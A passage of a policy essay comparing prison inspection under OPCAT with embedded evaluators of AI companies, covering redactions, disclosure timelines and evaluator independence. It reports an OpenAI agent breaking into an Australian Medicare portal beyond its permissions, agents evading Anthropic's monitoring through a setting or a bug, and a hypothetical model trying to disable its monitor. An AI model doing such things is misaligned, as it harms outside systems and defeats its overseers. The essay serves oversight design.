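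Article 16 of OPCAT sets similar rules for the SPT, which sends its findings confidentially to the state and, if relevant, to the national visiting body. Only the SPT's parent committee can make a public statement about a state that won't cooperate. If a state publishes part of a report, the SPT may publish the rest, which discourages states from releasing only the favorable passages.

Confidentiality makes it easier for a government to let foreign inspectors enter any cell. Officials read the findings first and can start fixing problems before journalists ask about them, and the inspectors can enter places closed to journalists. Gautier's model was the Red Cross, which also reports privately to the authorities holding the prisoners. The threat of a public statement gives the inspectors some leverage over a government that accepts the visits but ignores the reports.

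The CPT rarely carries out that threat. By July 2024 it had made 11 public statements in more than 30 years and over 500 visits. They concerned Turkey, Russia, Greece, Bulgaria, Belgium and Azerbaijan. Four were about Russia, so the first evidently didn't resolve the problems there. A statement also weakens the CPT's leverage somewhat, because the government then has less left to keep secret.

Most governments now consent to publication anyway, and at least a dozen have agreed in advance to let the CPT publish its reports on them automatically. Advance consent is more valuable than consent to a single finished report because a government gives it before knowing what the next report will contain.

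HM Inspectorate of Prisons doesn't need to promise confidentiality to get access, because a prison can't refuse it entry. It gives the prison service a chance to correct factual errors and then publishes its reports. OPCAT allows this because its confidentiality rule for SPT reports doesn't cover reports by national bodies. Article 23 also requires states to publish those bodies' annual reports.

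Embedded evaluators are in a weaker position than any of these visitors because the company can remove them. They would therefore be likely to accept more secrecy in return for access, and so far they have.

### What Anthropic redacted in November

The clearest example is METR's November 5, 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors develop AI faster.

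*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusions. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. METR based these conclusions on data on training runs and computing power, test scores for internal models, company forecasts and interviews with staff.

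According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusion that nothing foreseeable will slow the acceleration, which is perhaps the most alarming part of the report. A prison inspection report would have a similar gap if it called a segregation unit unsafe but the reasons were redacted.

The redactions were less damaging because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed what they were meant to hide.

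Mowshowitz thinks the published argument is only the part of the case METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous, so some of it could also give readers reasons for doubt.

A companion review published the same day shows what an outsider can add by reading both the public and private versions of a document. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested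 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close that estimate was to two. This difference affects how people judge the company's safety claims. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could presumably have redacted the private figures from the review, and it deserves some credit for allowing their publication.

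A list of redactions would not have revealed this problem, because the August sentence had no visible gap. An earlier METR review had a similar limit. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research contained no redactions, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A company can avoid visible redactions by writing a vaguer report.

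### An unused veto

Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on October 20 under much harsher terms, which let Anthropic block publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions and made only minor changes after its feedback. Two weeks later, under a narrower right to redact, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence.

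This is probably because the October reviewers had much less confidential information to reveal. They had read one internal report, while the November team had seen figures on training and computing power. The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness, because a company has nothing to redact if the evaluator learns nothing confidential.

A veto can also do harm even if the company never uses it. An evaluator who knows that the company can block the whole review has a reason to phrase criticism cautiously, or not to start a review likely to be unfavourable. If the company blocks one, readers may never learn that it existed, unless the agreement lets the evaluator announce the veto.

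Terms like these used to be more common. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that results from pre-release testing were covered by a confidentiality agreement or needed its approval before publication. Evaluators could publish independently only about models they tested after release. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models.

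One removal from that period is hard to justify as a safety measure, because a hacker or a rival could probably have done little with the removed text. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models, and METR wanted to mention differences between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft. The differences were relevant to whether OpenAI had followed METR's advice to state clearer criteria for its danger thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers pre-release drafts confidential. METR was at least able to disclose the removal, and said its conclusions hadn't changed.

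By the spring of 2026 the terms had improved. For the four-company pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date. They could still redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR noted this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the report. That spring, METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and described what Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

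### OpenAI's terms

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and whether subversion would be detectable. Each will also list the questions Apollo could not assess.

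The rule about unfavourable findings is sensible but hard to enforce. Suppose Apollo finds that a monitor missed 30 attempts by a model to disable it. Publishing this would embarrass OpenAI, but it would also reveal how a confidential monitoring system performs, so OpenAI could truthfully object that the finding discloses confidential information. The rule would help mainly with findings that contain nothing confidential, which are likely to be less interesting.

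It is also unclear who decides if Apollo and OpenAI disagree about a redaction. According to Apollo's summary, OpenAI has a right to *request* redactions, which leaves room for Apollo to refuse. EconoTimes instead reports that OpenAI may *remove* confidential information, which leaves Apollo no room to refuse.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, although OpenAI can see it before release and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will test at least one.

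This is the most serious restriction in any of the published agreements for oversight of internal deployment. The Hugging Face break-in mainly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce saw similar behaviour in an internal model this month, it could not include the finding in its public report. The full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the research teams would know, but nobody outside OpenAI's structure would have to be told.

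Constantin reported that OpenAI's September principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication, and OpenAI's November announcement has a section on "responsible disclosure periods". The practice comes from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw in a product typically tell the manufacturer first and allow a set time, often 90 days, for a fix. The practice also suits many findings about AI monitoring. A fixed delay is much easier to defend than a redaction, which can last as long as the company likes.

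### Who would benefit from the secrets?

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In explaining the November redactions, it adds that the evidence could speed up other AI developers.

The first reason is strong but often temporary. In March, METR found that changing one setting let an agent bypass Anthropic's monitoring. Naming the setting that day would have helped anyone who wanted to misuse an agent, but describing the flaw would have been much less dangerous once engineers had fixed it. Some details, such as a method of getting a model to help with a biological weapon, stay dangerous for longer, and evaluators should keep them out of public reports.

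Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for confidentiality from the public's point of view. A prison contractor's wish to hide its staffing costs wouldn't normally outweigh the public's interest in knowing that a wing had no night staff. But companies may refuse future access to evaluators who ignore their commercial concerns. A company also has a fair claim to keep some things from its competitors, such as the recipe for a training run, if they have little to do with risk.

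The risk of speeding up rivals is the hardest reason for redaction to assess, because withholding information on that ground serves both Anthropic's business and its stated safety goals. The company's chief executive has called on the industry to slow down. If a report explained which uses of AI had accelerated research most, every competitor could copy them, and development would probably go faster. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction out of this concern or ordinary commercial caution. METR could help by giving its own opinion on whether publishing each redacted item would have helped rivals much.

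Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made the opposing case in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She starts from the point that the science is immature and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Because companies' safety claims are mostly too general to verify or disprove, she thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views.

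She expects three benefits:

- Companies would learn how their competitors handle problems such as monitoring, in enough detail to try the same methods. Legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share this privately, so they mostly learn from what others publish.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a loss of control as much as anyone, but gain less than company staff do from moving fast.
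- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a careless or overly friendly one is difficult to tell from a good one.

The third benefit seems especially important while companies choose who evaluates them. Confidentiality mainly protects the company, but it can also shield a mediocre evaluator from scrutiny. A reader of the November report can see that METR thinks acceleration is about twofold, but can't check how well METR weighed the redacted evidence.

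Cotra accepts that limited time and redactions to protect intellectual property rule out perfect transparency. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could. Six weeks after her essay, her colleagues published a report that even a careful reader could not interpret nearly as well as they could.

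Her first benefit and Anthropic's third reason both involve competitors learning from a published report, but they would mostly learn different things. Preventive visitors need to report on permissions, missed alerts and incidents, and this evidence mainly shows rivals how to be more careful. Evidence about how quickly AI improves AI may show them how to go faster. Anthropic's reason therefore justifies much less secrecy about internal safeguards than about research speed, although the two overlap in places. For instance, a very good monitor might let a company run more agents with fewer people watching them.

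### Evaluators can leak too

A visitor who learns a company's secrets becomes another target for hackers. METR (2026) has been unusually open about this risk, disclosing two incidents in its own systems earlier that year.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the server's AI-written app silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that gives access to a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend credits worth about $600,000. METR's evaluations routinely involve heavy use and strange errors, so nobody noticed at first. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to companies' confidential data.

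The second incident came closer to exposing secrets. In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing credentials. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished test data accessible in principle, including data from sensitive models that somebody had added by accident. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never discovered it, and saw no sign that they had accessed anything confidential. It treated both incidents as near-misses, hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

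METR already had fairly elaborate precautions, including six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames for unreleased models, such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). Only the researchers on an evaluation can see that model's outputs. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR warns them that even confirming they *don't* have access to something can give information away. It also asks staff not to make sweeping comments such as "no lab is close to doing this", except in official communications. These rules are reasonable, but they mean some of the best-informed people outside the companies have to stay vague in public debate.

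The incidents are a better argument for controlling copies than for keeping visitors out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that any organisation holding a secret has a 3% chance of losing it in a given year. If the company, an evaluator and a government agency each keep a copy, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%.

If the other two read it only on the company's machines, the risk stays closer to 3%, although a reader can still remember something and repeat it. If an evaluator stores material from four companies, one break-in could also expose all four. METR's embedded team at Anthropic uses company equipment, which should avoid much of this risk.

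The companies aren't necessarily secure either. According to a summary in EconoTimes, the *Financial Times* has reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are highly vulnerable to state hackers. A company that cites security to limit an evaluator's access should be able to show that the evaluator's security is weaker than its own.

### A full report for a public authority

The SPT sends its confidential report on a prison to the state, which can replace the prison governor or close a wing, whereas a confidential report on an AI company normally goes to the company itself. When the company then redacts the public version, the full evidence may never reach anyone with power over the company.

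As a third option, evaluators could write a full report for a public authority and a shorter one for everyone else. Transluce's full report to the OpenAI board committee is the closest existing arrangement, but the committee is part of the organisation it oversees. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full November report. A subpoena could work once, in a case that had already attracted attention, but preventive oversight requires the full version every time.

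California already requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, and the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. If the same officials also received evaluators' full reports, they could check the summaries against them.

The two versions might divide the material like this:

| Finding | Full report to the authority | Public report |
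|---|---|---|
| A monitor misses some agents | The exact flaw and how to reproduce it | That a gap existed and for how long; the details once the company has fixed it |
| Agents can change training code | Which agents, projects and systems | How widespread the permission is and whether a person checks the changes |
| AI is speeding up research | Internal measurements and the bottleneck analysis | The estimated range, the main reasons for doubt and how much rests on withheld evidence |
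| An internal-only model misbehaved | Logs and the model's identity | What it did, what harm followed and that the company had not released it |

This arrangement would have improved on what happened in November, because officials could have read the bottleneck analysis and asked Anthropic about it without any competitor seeing it. In August they could have asked why "just below two, and plausibly above" had become "not yet by a factor of 2". The arrangement would also let someone outside OpenAI read the results of Transluce's tests on internal-only models.

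The authority would be another place secrets could leak from, which is a reason for its staff to read the most sensitive material at the company. It would also need staff who can understand the evidence. Companies might tell evaluators less if everything they said reached officials who could penalise them. This is a drawback under voluntary arrangements, because a company that regretted its openness could narrow the evaluators' next assignment.

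A government may also have its own reasons to keep findings secret, as the secrecy around the White House's testing framework suggests. If the full report goes only to that government, the findings could stay hidden. Evaluators should therefore be able to publish the short version on a fixed date, whether or not the government approves.

The authority could be more useful in disputes over redactions. At present, a company can have a passage redacted just by asserting that it is sensitive, and the evaluator can tell readers that it is missing. If the company had to persuade an official who had read the passage, it might ask for fewer redactions. The official could also set an end date for each redaction, since a training method that would help rivals now may be common knowledge within a year.

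OPCAT's rule on partial publication would be easy to add. If a company quoted a reassuring sentence from the full report, the evaluator could publish the surrounding findings, apart from details that would help an attacker. The company could still keep the report confidential, but not while using the favourable parts as advertising.

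## What happens after a visit?

Preventive visitors can't order a prison governor to hire nurses or close a wing, so they depend on others to act on their reports, whether public or confidential. To get results, they raise problems before they leave, put recommendations in writing, press for an answer and come back to see what has changed.

### A duty to answer

Article 22 of OPCAT requires a state's authorities to examine the recommendations of its national visiting body and discuss implementation with it. Article 12 creates the same duty towards the SPT. Neither article requires the authorities to accept the recommendations or sets a deadline. A ministry complies with the treaty if it reads a recommendation for more night staff, meets the visitors and explains why it won't pay for them.

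OHCHR advises states to write this duty into the law that sets up the visiting body, and to apply it to "other stakeholders" as well as the authorities. These stakeholders could include a company that runs a prison under contract.

A duty to discuss recommendations, rather than obey them, is useful because visitors can be right about a problem and wrong about the remedy. For example, they might recommend more cell searches to reduce violence on a wing when the governor knows that most of the fights start in the lunch queue. He can propose a different fix in a discussion, but an order would commit him to the searches. The Association for the Prevention of Torture expects visitors to have these discussions with both the institution and the national authorities. They need both because a governor can get a broken phone repaired the same day but can't do much about overcrowding.

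When the authorities don't answer, most visiting bodies can only publicize the failure, as the CPT does in its rare public statements. In England, the prison inspectorate can also trigger a deadline for a response.

### Urgent Notification, step by step

If inspectors find serious problems at a prison, the chief inspector can issue an Urgent Notification to the justice secretary. According to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Urgent Notifications and IRPs*, inspectors consider the prison's scores, any earlier poor results, the type of prison and how vulnerable its prisoners are. They also consider whether the prison has failed to deal with known concerns and whether they trust it to improve. No score triggers a notification automatically, so two equally bad prisons could be treated differently if inspectors trust one more than the other to improve.

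The process then runs to a timetable, which the government sets out in *The Urgent Notification process*:

1. The inspectors tell the governor in person.
2. Within seven days of the end of the inspection, the chief inspector writes to the justice secretary and publishes the letter.
3. Senior officials appoint someone to lead the response, and until day 21 a working group diagnoses the problems and develops detailed actions.
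4. Officials prepare the reply on days 22 to 27, and the justice secretary publishes it with an action plan by day 28.
5. Inspectors return eight to 12 months after the inspection for an independent review of progress.

The public learns of the problem within a week of the inspection and sees a plan within five weeks. The letter comes out before the full inspection report, which takes longer to write.

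The 28-day deadline comes from a protocol between the inspectorate and the Ministry of Justice. The justice secretary who signed it in 2017 accepted that he and his successors would be publicly accountable for their response. An AI company could sign a similar protocol with its evaluators without waiting for legislation.

Woodhill, a men's prison in Milton Keynes, received its first notification in 2023. According to *Second Urgent Notification for HMP Woodhill* (2026), the chief inspector triggered another on March 19, 2026, and the justice secretary published his response and action plan 28 days later, on April 16. In *Urgent Notification*, the letter containing that response, Lammy (2026) pointed out that he had replied within the agreed time. If the inspectors keep to their timetable, they will return to Woodhill between about mid-November 2026 and mid-March 2027.

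Ministers tend to use all the time they have to reply. The replies in *Urgent notification for HMP Manchester* (2024), *Urgent notification for HMP Pentonville* (2025) and *Urgent notification for HMP Swaleside* also came out on day 28, the last day allowed. The three prisons presumably had different problems, so the deadline seems to determine when the reply appears. A shorter deadline might therefore bring faster replies, although a minister with only a week might publish a vaguer plan.

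Woodhill's second notification is less encouraging. The government has to publish a plan on time, but the plan it published after the first notification either didn't work or didn't last. One prison isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

### Counting what gets fixed

A progress review lasts about two and a half days and usually follows up no more than 15 concerns. The inspectors announce it at least three months ahead and tell the prison which concerns they will check. For each one they choose between four grades:

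- **No meaningful progress:** leaders have no realistic plan under way.
- **Insufficient progress:** leaders have started on a realistic plan, but results for prisoners are improving too slowly or not at all.
- **Reasonable progress:** the plan is working, with some early improvement for prisoners.
- **Good progress:** leaders have carried out the plan and prisoners are clearly better off.

The grades depend on results as well as the steps a prison has taken. A governor who writes a new policy on violence, trains the staff and sets up a weekly meeting can still get "insufficient" if prisoners are stabbed as often as before.

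They also make it hard to say what share of concerns a prison has resolved. A review might grade three concerns "good", six "reasonable", four "insufficient" and two "no meaningful progress". The prison could then claim acceptable progress on 60% of the concerns, while a critic could say it had fixed only 20%. Both figures would cover only the concerns that inspectors chose to follow up, and the prison had months to work on those in particular. An average across all the reviews would also be biased, because inspectors do these reviews only at prisons that worried them.

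US immigration detention offers a rough comparison. In fiscal year 2017, ICE's on-site monitors resolved about 70% of the deficiencies they noted. That rate is respectable, but the monitors were there to follow up on each problem, and many of the deficiencies may have been easy to correct. The rate also ignores severity, so a missing form counts as much as a broken alarm.

### What an AI company owes an evaluator

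GovAI proposes that evaluators report their findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go on to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

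Each of these recipients has drawbacks. The safety lead may want to play down an awkward finding, or may lack the authority to impose an expensive fix. A board has that authority but may not be independent enough to use it. GovAI thinks it may be difficult to agree on a way for evaluators to report to government while companies host them voluntarily, because such reporting would expose the companies to more legal risk. It therefore treats reporting to government as an addition to its basic recommendations.

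The company would also have to publish a list of the recommendations it will adopt, a plan and timeline for adopting them, and its reasons for declining any others. It would then report periodically on its progress. This is stricter than Article 22 of OPCAT, which doesn't require authorities to explain themselves in public. But GovAI doesn't specify how many days any step should take or which findings should trigger escalation.

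Apollo Research, which also wants findings to influence companies' decisions, proposes testing specific safety claims that the company makes. These tests could have more influence if the company said in advance how it would respond to a claim being proved false. OpenAI, for example, could commit to suspending the relevant internal use as soon as Apollo found a clear attempt at subversion. Without such a commitment, a false claim would only embarrass the company, which could keep using the model while disputing the finding's importance.

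The agreements made in the autumn of 2026 seem to be much clearer about publication than about how companies must respond. Apollo's summary of the terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, covers its reports, redactions and employees' statements, but doesn't mention any duty on OpenAI to reply. OpenAI does have a protocol for "oversight and dispute resolution", which could help if an assessor and a research team disagree, but a dispute procedure is not a deadline for fixing a monitor. Anthropic has promised that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but that promise doesn't commit Anthropic to respond to them.

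The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ from those of company staff. This would show readers that a dispute exists, but it wouldn't oblige the company to resolve it.

Under Transluce's agreement, the full report goes to the best recipient, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has said that this committee can delay a model's release until the company addresses safety concerns. It is less clear whether the committee can halt a model's use inside the company, and its power to delay releases doesn't apply to models that OpenAI never plans to release.

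Companies sometimes act quickly without being obliged to. While testing Anthropic's monitoring in March, METR found a bug that left some agents unmonitored when other agents had started them. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR's public report described no formal procedure for handling a refusal, but such an easy, uncontroversial repair didn't need one. A formal obligation would matter more if evaluators recommended pausing the company's largest training run for two weeks, because many people in the company would have reasons to resist.

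### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The model didn't need an account or password because it had found a way to make the agency's server run instructions sent through a public reporting page. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model reached four government systems in all.

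When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal, it accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any individual's records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in. On September 10 it sent a five-paragraph email to a public Services Australia inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff read it on September 11 and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, on September 15. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

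The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman earlier that month and said that Altman hadn't mentioned the breach. The prime minister complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

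The gap between the breach and the email was 84 days. If "mid-August" means August 15, OpenAI took 58 days to notice the breach and another 26 to report it. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident can shorten only the 26 days:

| Deadline after discovery | Latest date for the notice | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days, as for an Urgent Notification | September 12 | 0 |
| 15 days, as in California's incident rule | August 30 | 11 |
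| 72 hours, as in New York's | August 18 | 23 |
| 24 hours | August 16 | 25 |

OpenAI would have met a 28-day deadline with two days to spare. The two state laws probably wouldn't have helped. New York's wasn't yet in force. California's law defines a critical safety incident mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and reports under it go to California officials, who had no responsibility for a server in Australia.

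Even the 24-hour deadline would have left Australia uninformed for 59 days, so a duty to look for incidents would have saved more time than a duty to report them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when a different incident led it to search its old records. In late May, it had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. If it had then checked every training and evaluation run each week for unauthorised contact with outside systems, it might have found the June 18 breach within days. This assumes the logs showed the contact clearly enough for someone to recognise it.

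An embedded evaluator could have done the same search, but only with access to all the runs, not just those the company's monitors had flagged.

OpenAI would have saved a few more days by calling the Signals Directorate directly, because specialists could have started work on the day they heard. Instead, five days passed between OpenAI's email and the report to the directorate, and another week passed before Services Australia contacted OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra. OpenAI can't be blamed for everything that happened after September 10, but a company that has broken into a government's computers should do more than write to a general inbox.

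The delay was discourteous and also risky, because the agency had no reason to fix the flaw until it knew about it, and anyone else who found the same route could have used it in the meantime. The first notice could have been two sentences naming the page and the method. OpenAI was right to want a complete account, but it could have sent that later, just as the chief inspector publishes a short letter before the full report.

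### Twenty-eight days is too long

Findings about an AI company's internal models go out of date much faster than findings about a prison. Anthropic is known to have used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, and a 28-day wait for a reply would have taken up two-thirds of that time. Inspectors who returned eight months later might examine a model that nobody was using any more.

OpenAI had even less time before the Hugging Face break-in, which came two weeks after the June 27 security flag. A 28-day deadline for responding to that flag would have fallen two weeks after the break-in, while a seven-day deadline, like the one for the chief inspector's letter, would have fallen a week before it.

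Ordinary recommendations can still go at something like the prison pace. If an evaluator thinks a company should redesign how it reviews alerts, a month is a reasonable time to produce a plan. The company needs a separate channel for urgent findings, with triggers that it and the evaluator agree on before anything happens. It might look like this:

| Trigger | First notice | Who can stop the activity |
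|---|---|---|
| An agent enters an outside system without permission | Within 24 hours, to the system's owner and the national cyber agency | The company's safety lead halts the run, and the owner closes the flaw |
| A monitor fails to cover a group of agents | Within 24 hours, to the safety lead | The safety lead suspends those agents' riskier permissions |
| A model tries to disable or evade oversight during internal use | Within six hours to the safety lead, and within three days to the board | The safety lead takes the model off that work, and the board decides when it may return |
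| The company misses the agreed date for a serious fix | Within seven days, to the board and a public authority | The board, or the authority if the law gives it that power |

The exact hours are open to argument, but it matters more that the triggers describe events people can recognise quickly. People could argue for a week about what counts as "a serious safety concern", but they can agree sooner on whether an agent entered somebody else's system. A list of named events will miss some dangers, so evaluators should also be able to use the channel for unlisted ones if they give their reasons in writing.

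The safety lead needs the authority to stop an activity without asking the team that runs it. The warning about poor monitoring that House Democrats described reached senior people at OpenAI, but they also had a release schedule to protect. The company should give this authority to someone whose bonus and promotion don't depend on that schedule.

Giving evaluators the power to stop an activity themselves would be a mistake. Prison visitors don't run prisons, and evaluators who could halt a training run would share responsibility for every decision to let one continue. Companies would probably also show them less. A "stop or explain" rule seems better. When an evaluator reports a trigger, the safety lead would have 24 hours either to stop the activity or to send the board written reasons for letting it continue, with a copy to the evaluator.

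False alarms would be fairly common, so each stop should cover as little as possible. Taking one group of agents off the internet for a day is an inconvenience, but freezing all of a company's research would be so disruptive that nobody would dare report a doubtful case. The stop could also end automatically after 72 hours unless the safety lead renewed it. That would prevent a mistaken alarm from blocking work indefinitely and force someone to decide whether the problem was fixed.

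An embedded evaluator could test a fix almost immediately, which a prison inspector can rarely do. If a company says that its monitor now catches relabelled agents, the evaluator can relabel 50 test agents that afternoon and count how many the monitor catches. The inspectorate's four grades would work well here, because a company whose monitor still misses 20 of the 50 under a new policy should be graded as having made insufficient progress.

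If an incident affects someone outside the company and the company misses its deadline for notifying them, the evaluator should be able to send the first notice. This would need an exception to the usual confidentiality terms, limited to what the victim needs to protect itself. In the Medicare case, that would have been the page's address and a description of the flaw.

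## What makes visitors independent of the institution they visit?

An evaluator who tells a company that its repair has failed, or warns a victim before the company does, must be able to keep working even if the company is annoyed. Prison inspectors need the same independence from the ministry that runs the prisons. This independence depends on arrangements such as who appoints, pays and can dismiss the inspectors.

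### Six parts of independence

Article 18 of OPCAT requires a state to guarantee the functional independence of its NPM and the independence of the NPM's staff. The state must also provide enough money, ensure that members have the necessary expertise, and give "due consideration" to the Paris Principles. The UN General Assembly adopted these principles in 1993 for national human rights institutions, which states fund but are not supposed to control. Article 35 gives members of the SPT and the NPMs the privileges and immunities they need to work independently.

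Most of the detail comes from guidance in which OHCHR and the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture tell states to fund and protect their NPMs but not to supervise them. Each part addresses a weakness that has appeared somewhere in practice.

First, a constitution or statute should set out the powers of the national preventive mechanism (NPM), so that a minister can't narrow them without changing the law. Armenia's parliament designated its human rights defender as the NPM in 2008, but the law gives no detail on how the NPM should work. The UK designated its NPM through a ministerial statement rather than an act of Parliament.

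The law should also fix members' terms of office and list the grounds for dismissing them. OHCHR suggests that five years may be long enough for members to be effective without worrying too much about their prospects. In England, the justice secretary chooses the chief inspector of prisons. In 2014 the chief inspector, Nick Hardwick, learned that he would have to reapply to keep his job, and he declined. He had published many critical reports on the minister's prisons. Nobody has shown that the reports were why he had to reapply, but the episode gives a chief inspector who hopes for a second term a reason to be cautious about criticizing the minister's prisons.

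In June 2019, Brazil's President Jair Bolsonaro issued a decree that removed all 11 experts from the country's torture prevention body and made their posts unpaid. The Supreme Court struck the decree down in 2022.

An NPM should draft its own budget, submit it to parliament or another relevant authority, and decide how to spend the money. HM Inspectorate of Prisons gets most of its funding from the Ministry of Justice, which also runs the prisons. A minister who disliked its reports could reduce the number of inspections by cutting its budget, without censoring any reports.

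NPMs should choose their own staff too. England's prison inspectorate has long employed some inspectors on secondment from the prison service. These secondees know where a prison is likely to hide its problems, but they also expect to return to the employer they are criticising.

OHCHR's rule on conflicts of interest covers perceived conflicts as well as real ones, and personal connections as well as jobs. An inspector may have to resign over such a conflict even without proof that they favoured anyone. Paul McDowell, the chief inspector of probation for England and Wales, resigned in 2015 because his wife was a senior manager at Sodexo, a company that had won contracts to run probation services.

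Finally, visitors should control their own work programme, including where they go and when. England's prison inspectorate mostly does, but the Prison Act 1952 lets the justice secretary direct the chief inspector to report on particular matters, and each such report takes inspectors away from work they had chosen.

The immunities under Article 35 protect all this work. OHCHR lists immunity from arrest, from the seizure or surveillance of papers, and from legal action over anything members say or write in the course of their duties. AI evaluators have no similar immunities. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies for "reasonable protections against retaliatory litigation", which is much less than Article 35 provides.

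### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Nobody seems to have tested these rules on prison inspectors, but the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested some of them in an experiment on pollution auditors, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

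The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant;
- technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

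Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly on the plants that weren't paying them. This suggests the old system made ordinary firms dishonest, rather than attracting unusually dishonest ones.

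The plants also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. The plants presumably cut emissions because the honest reports went to a regulator that could order them to close.

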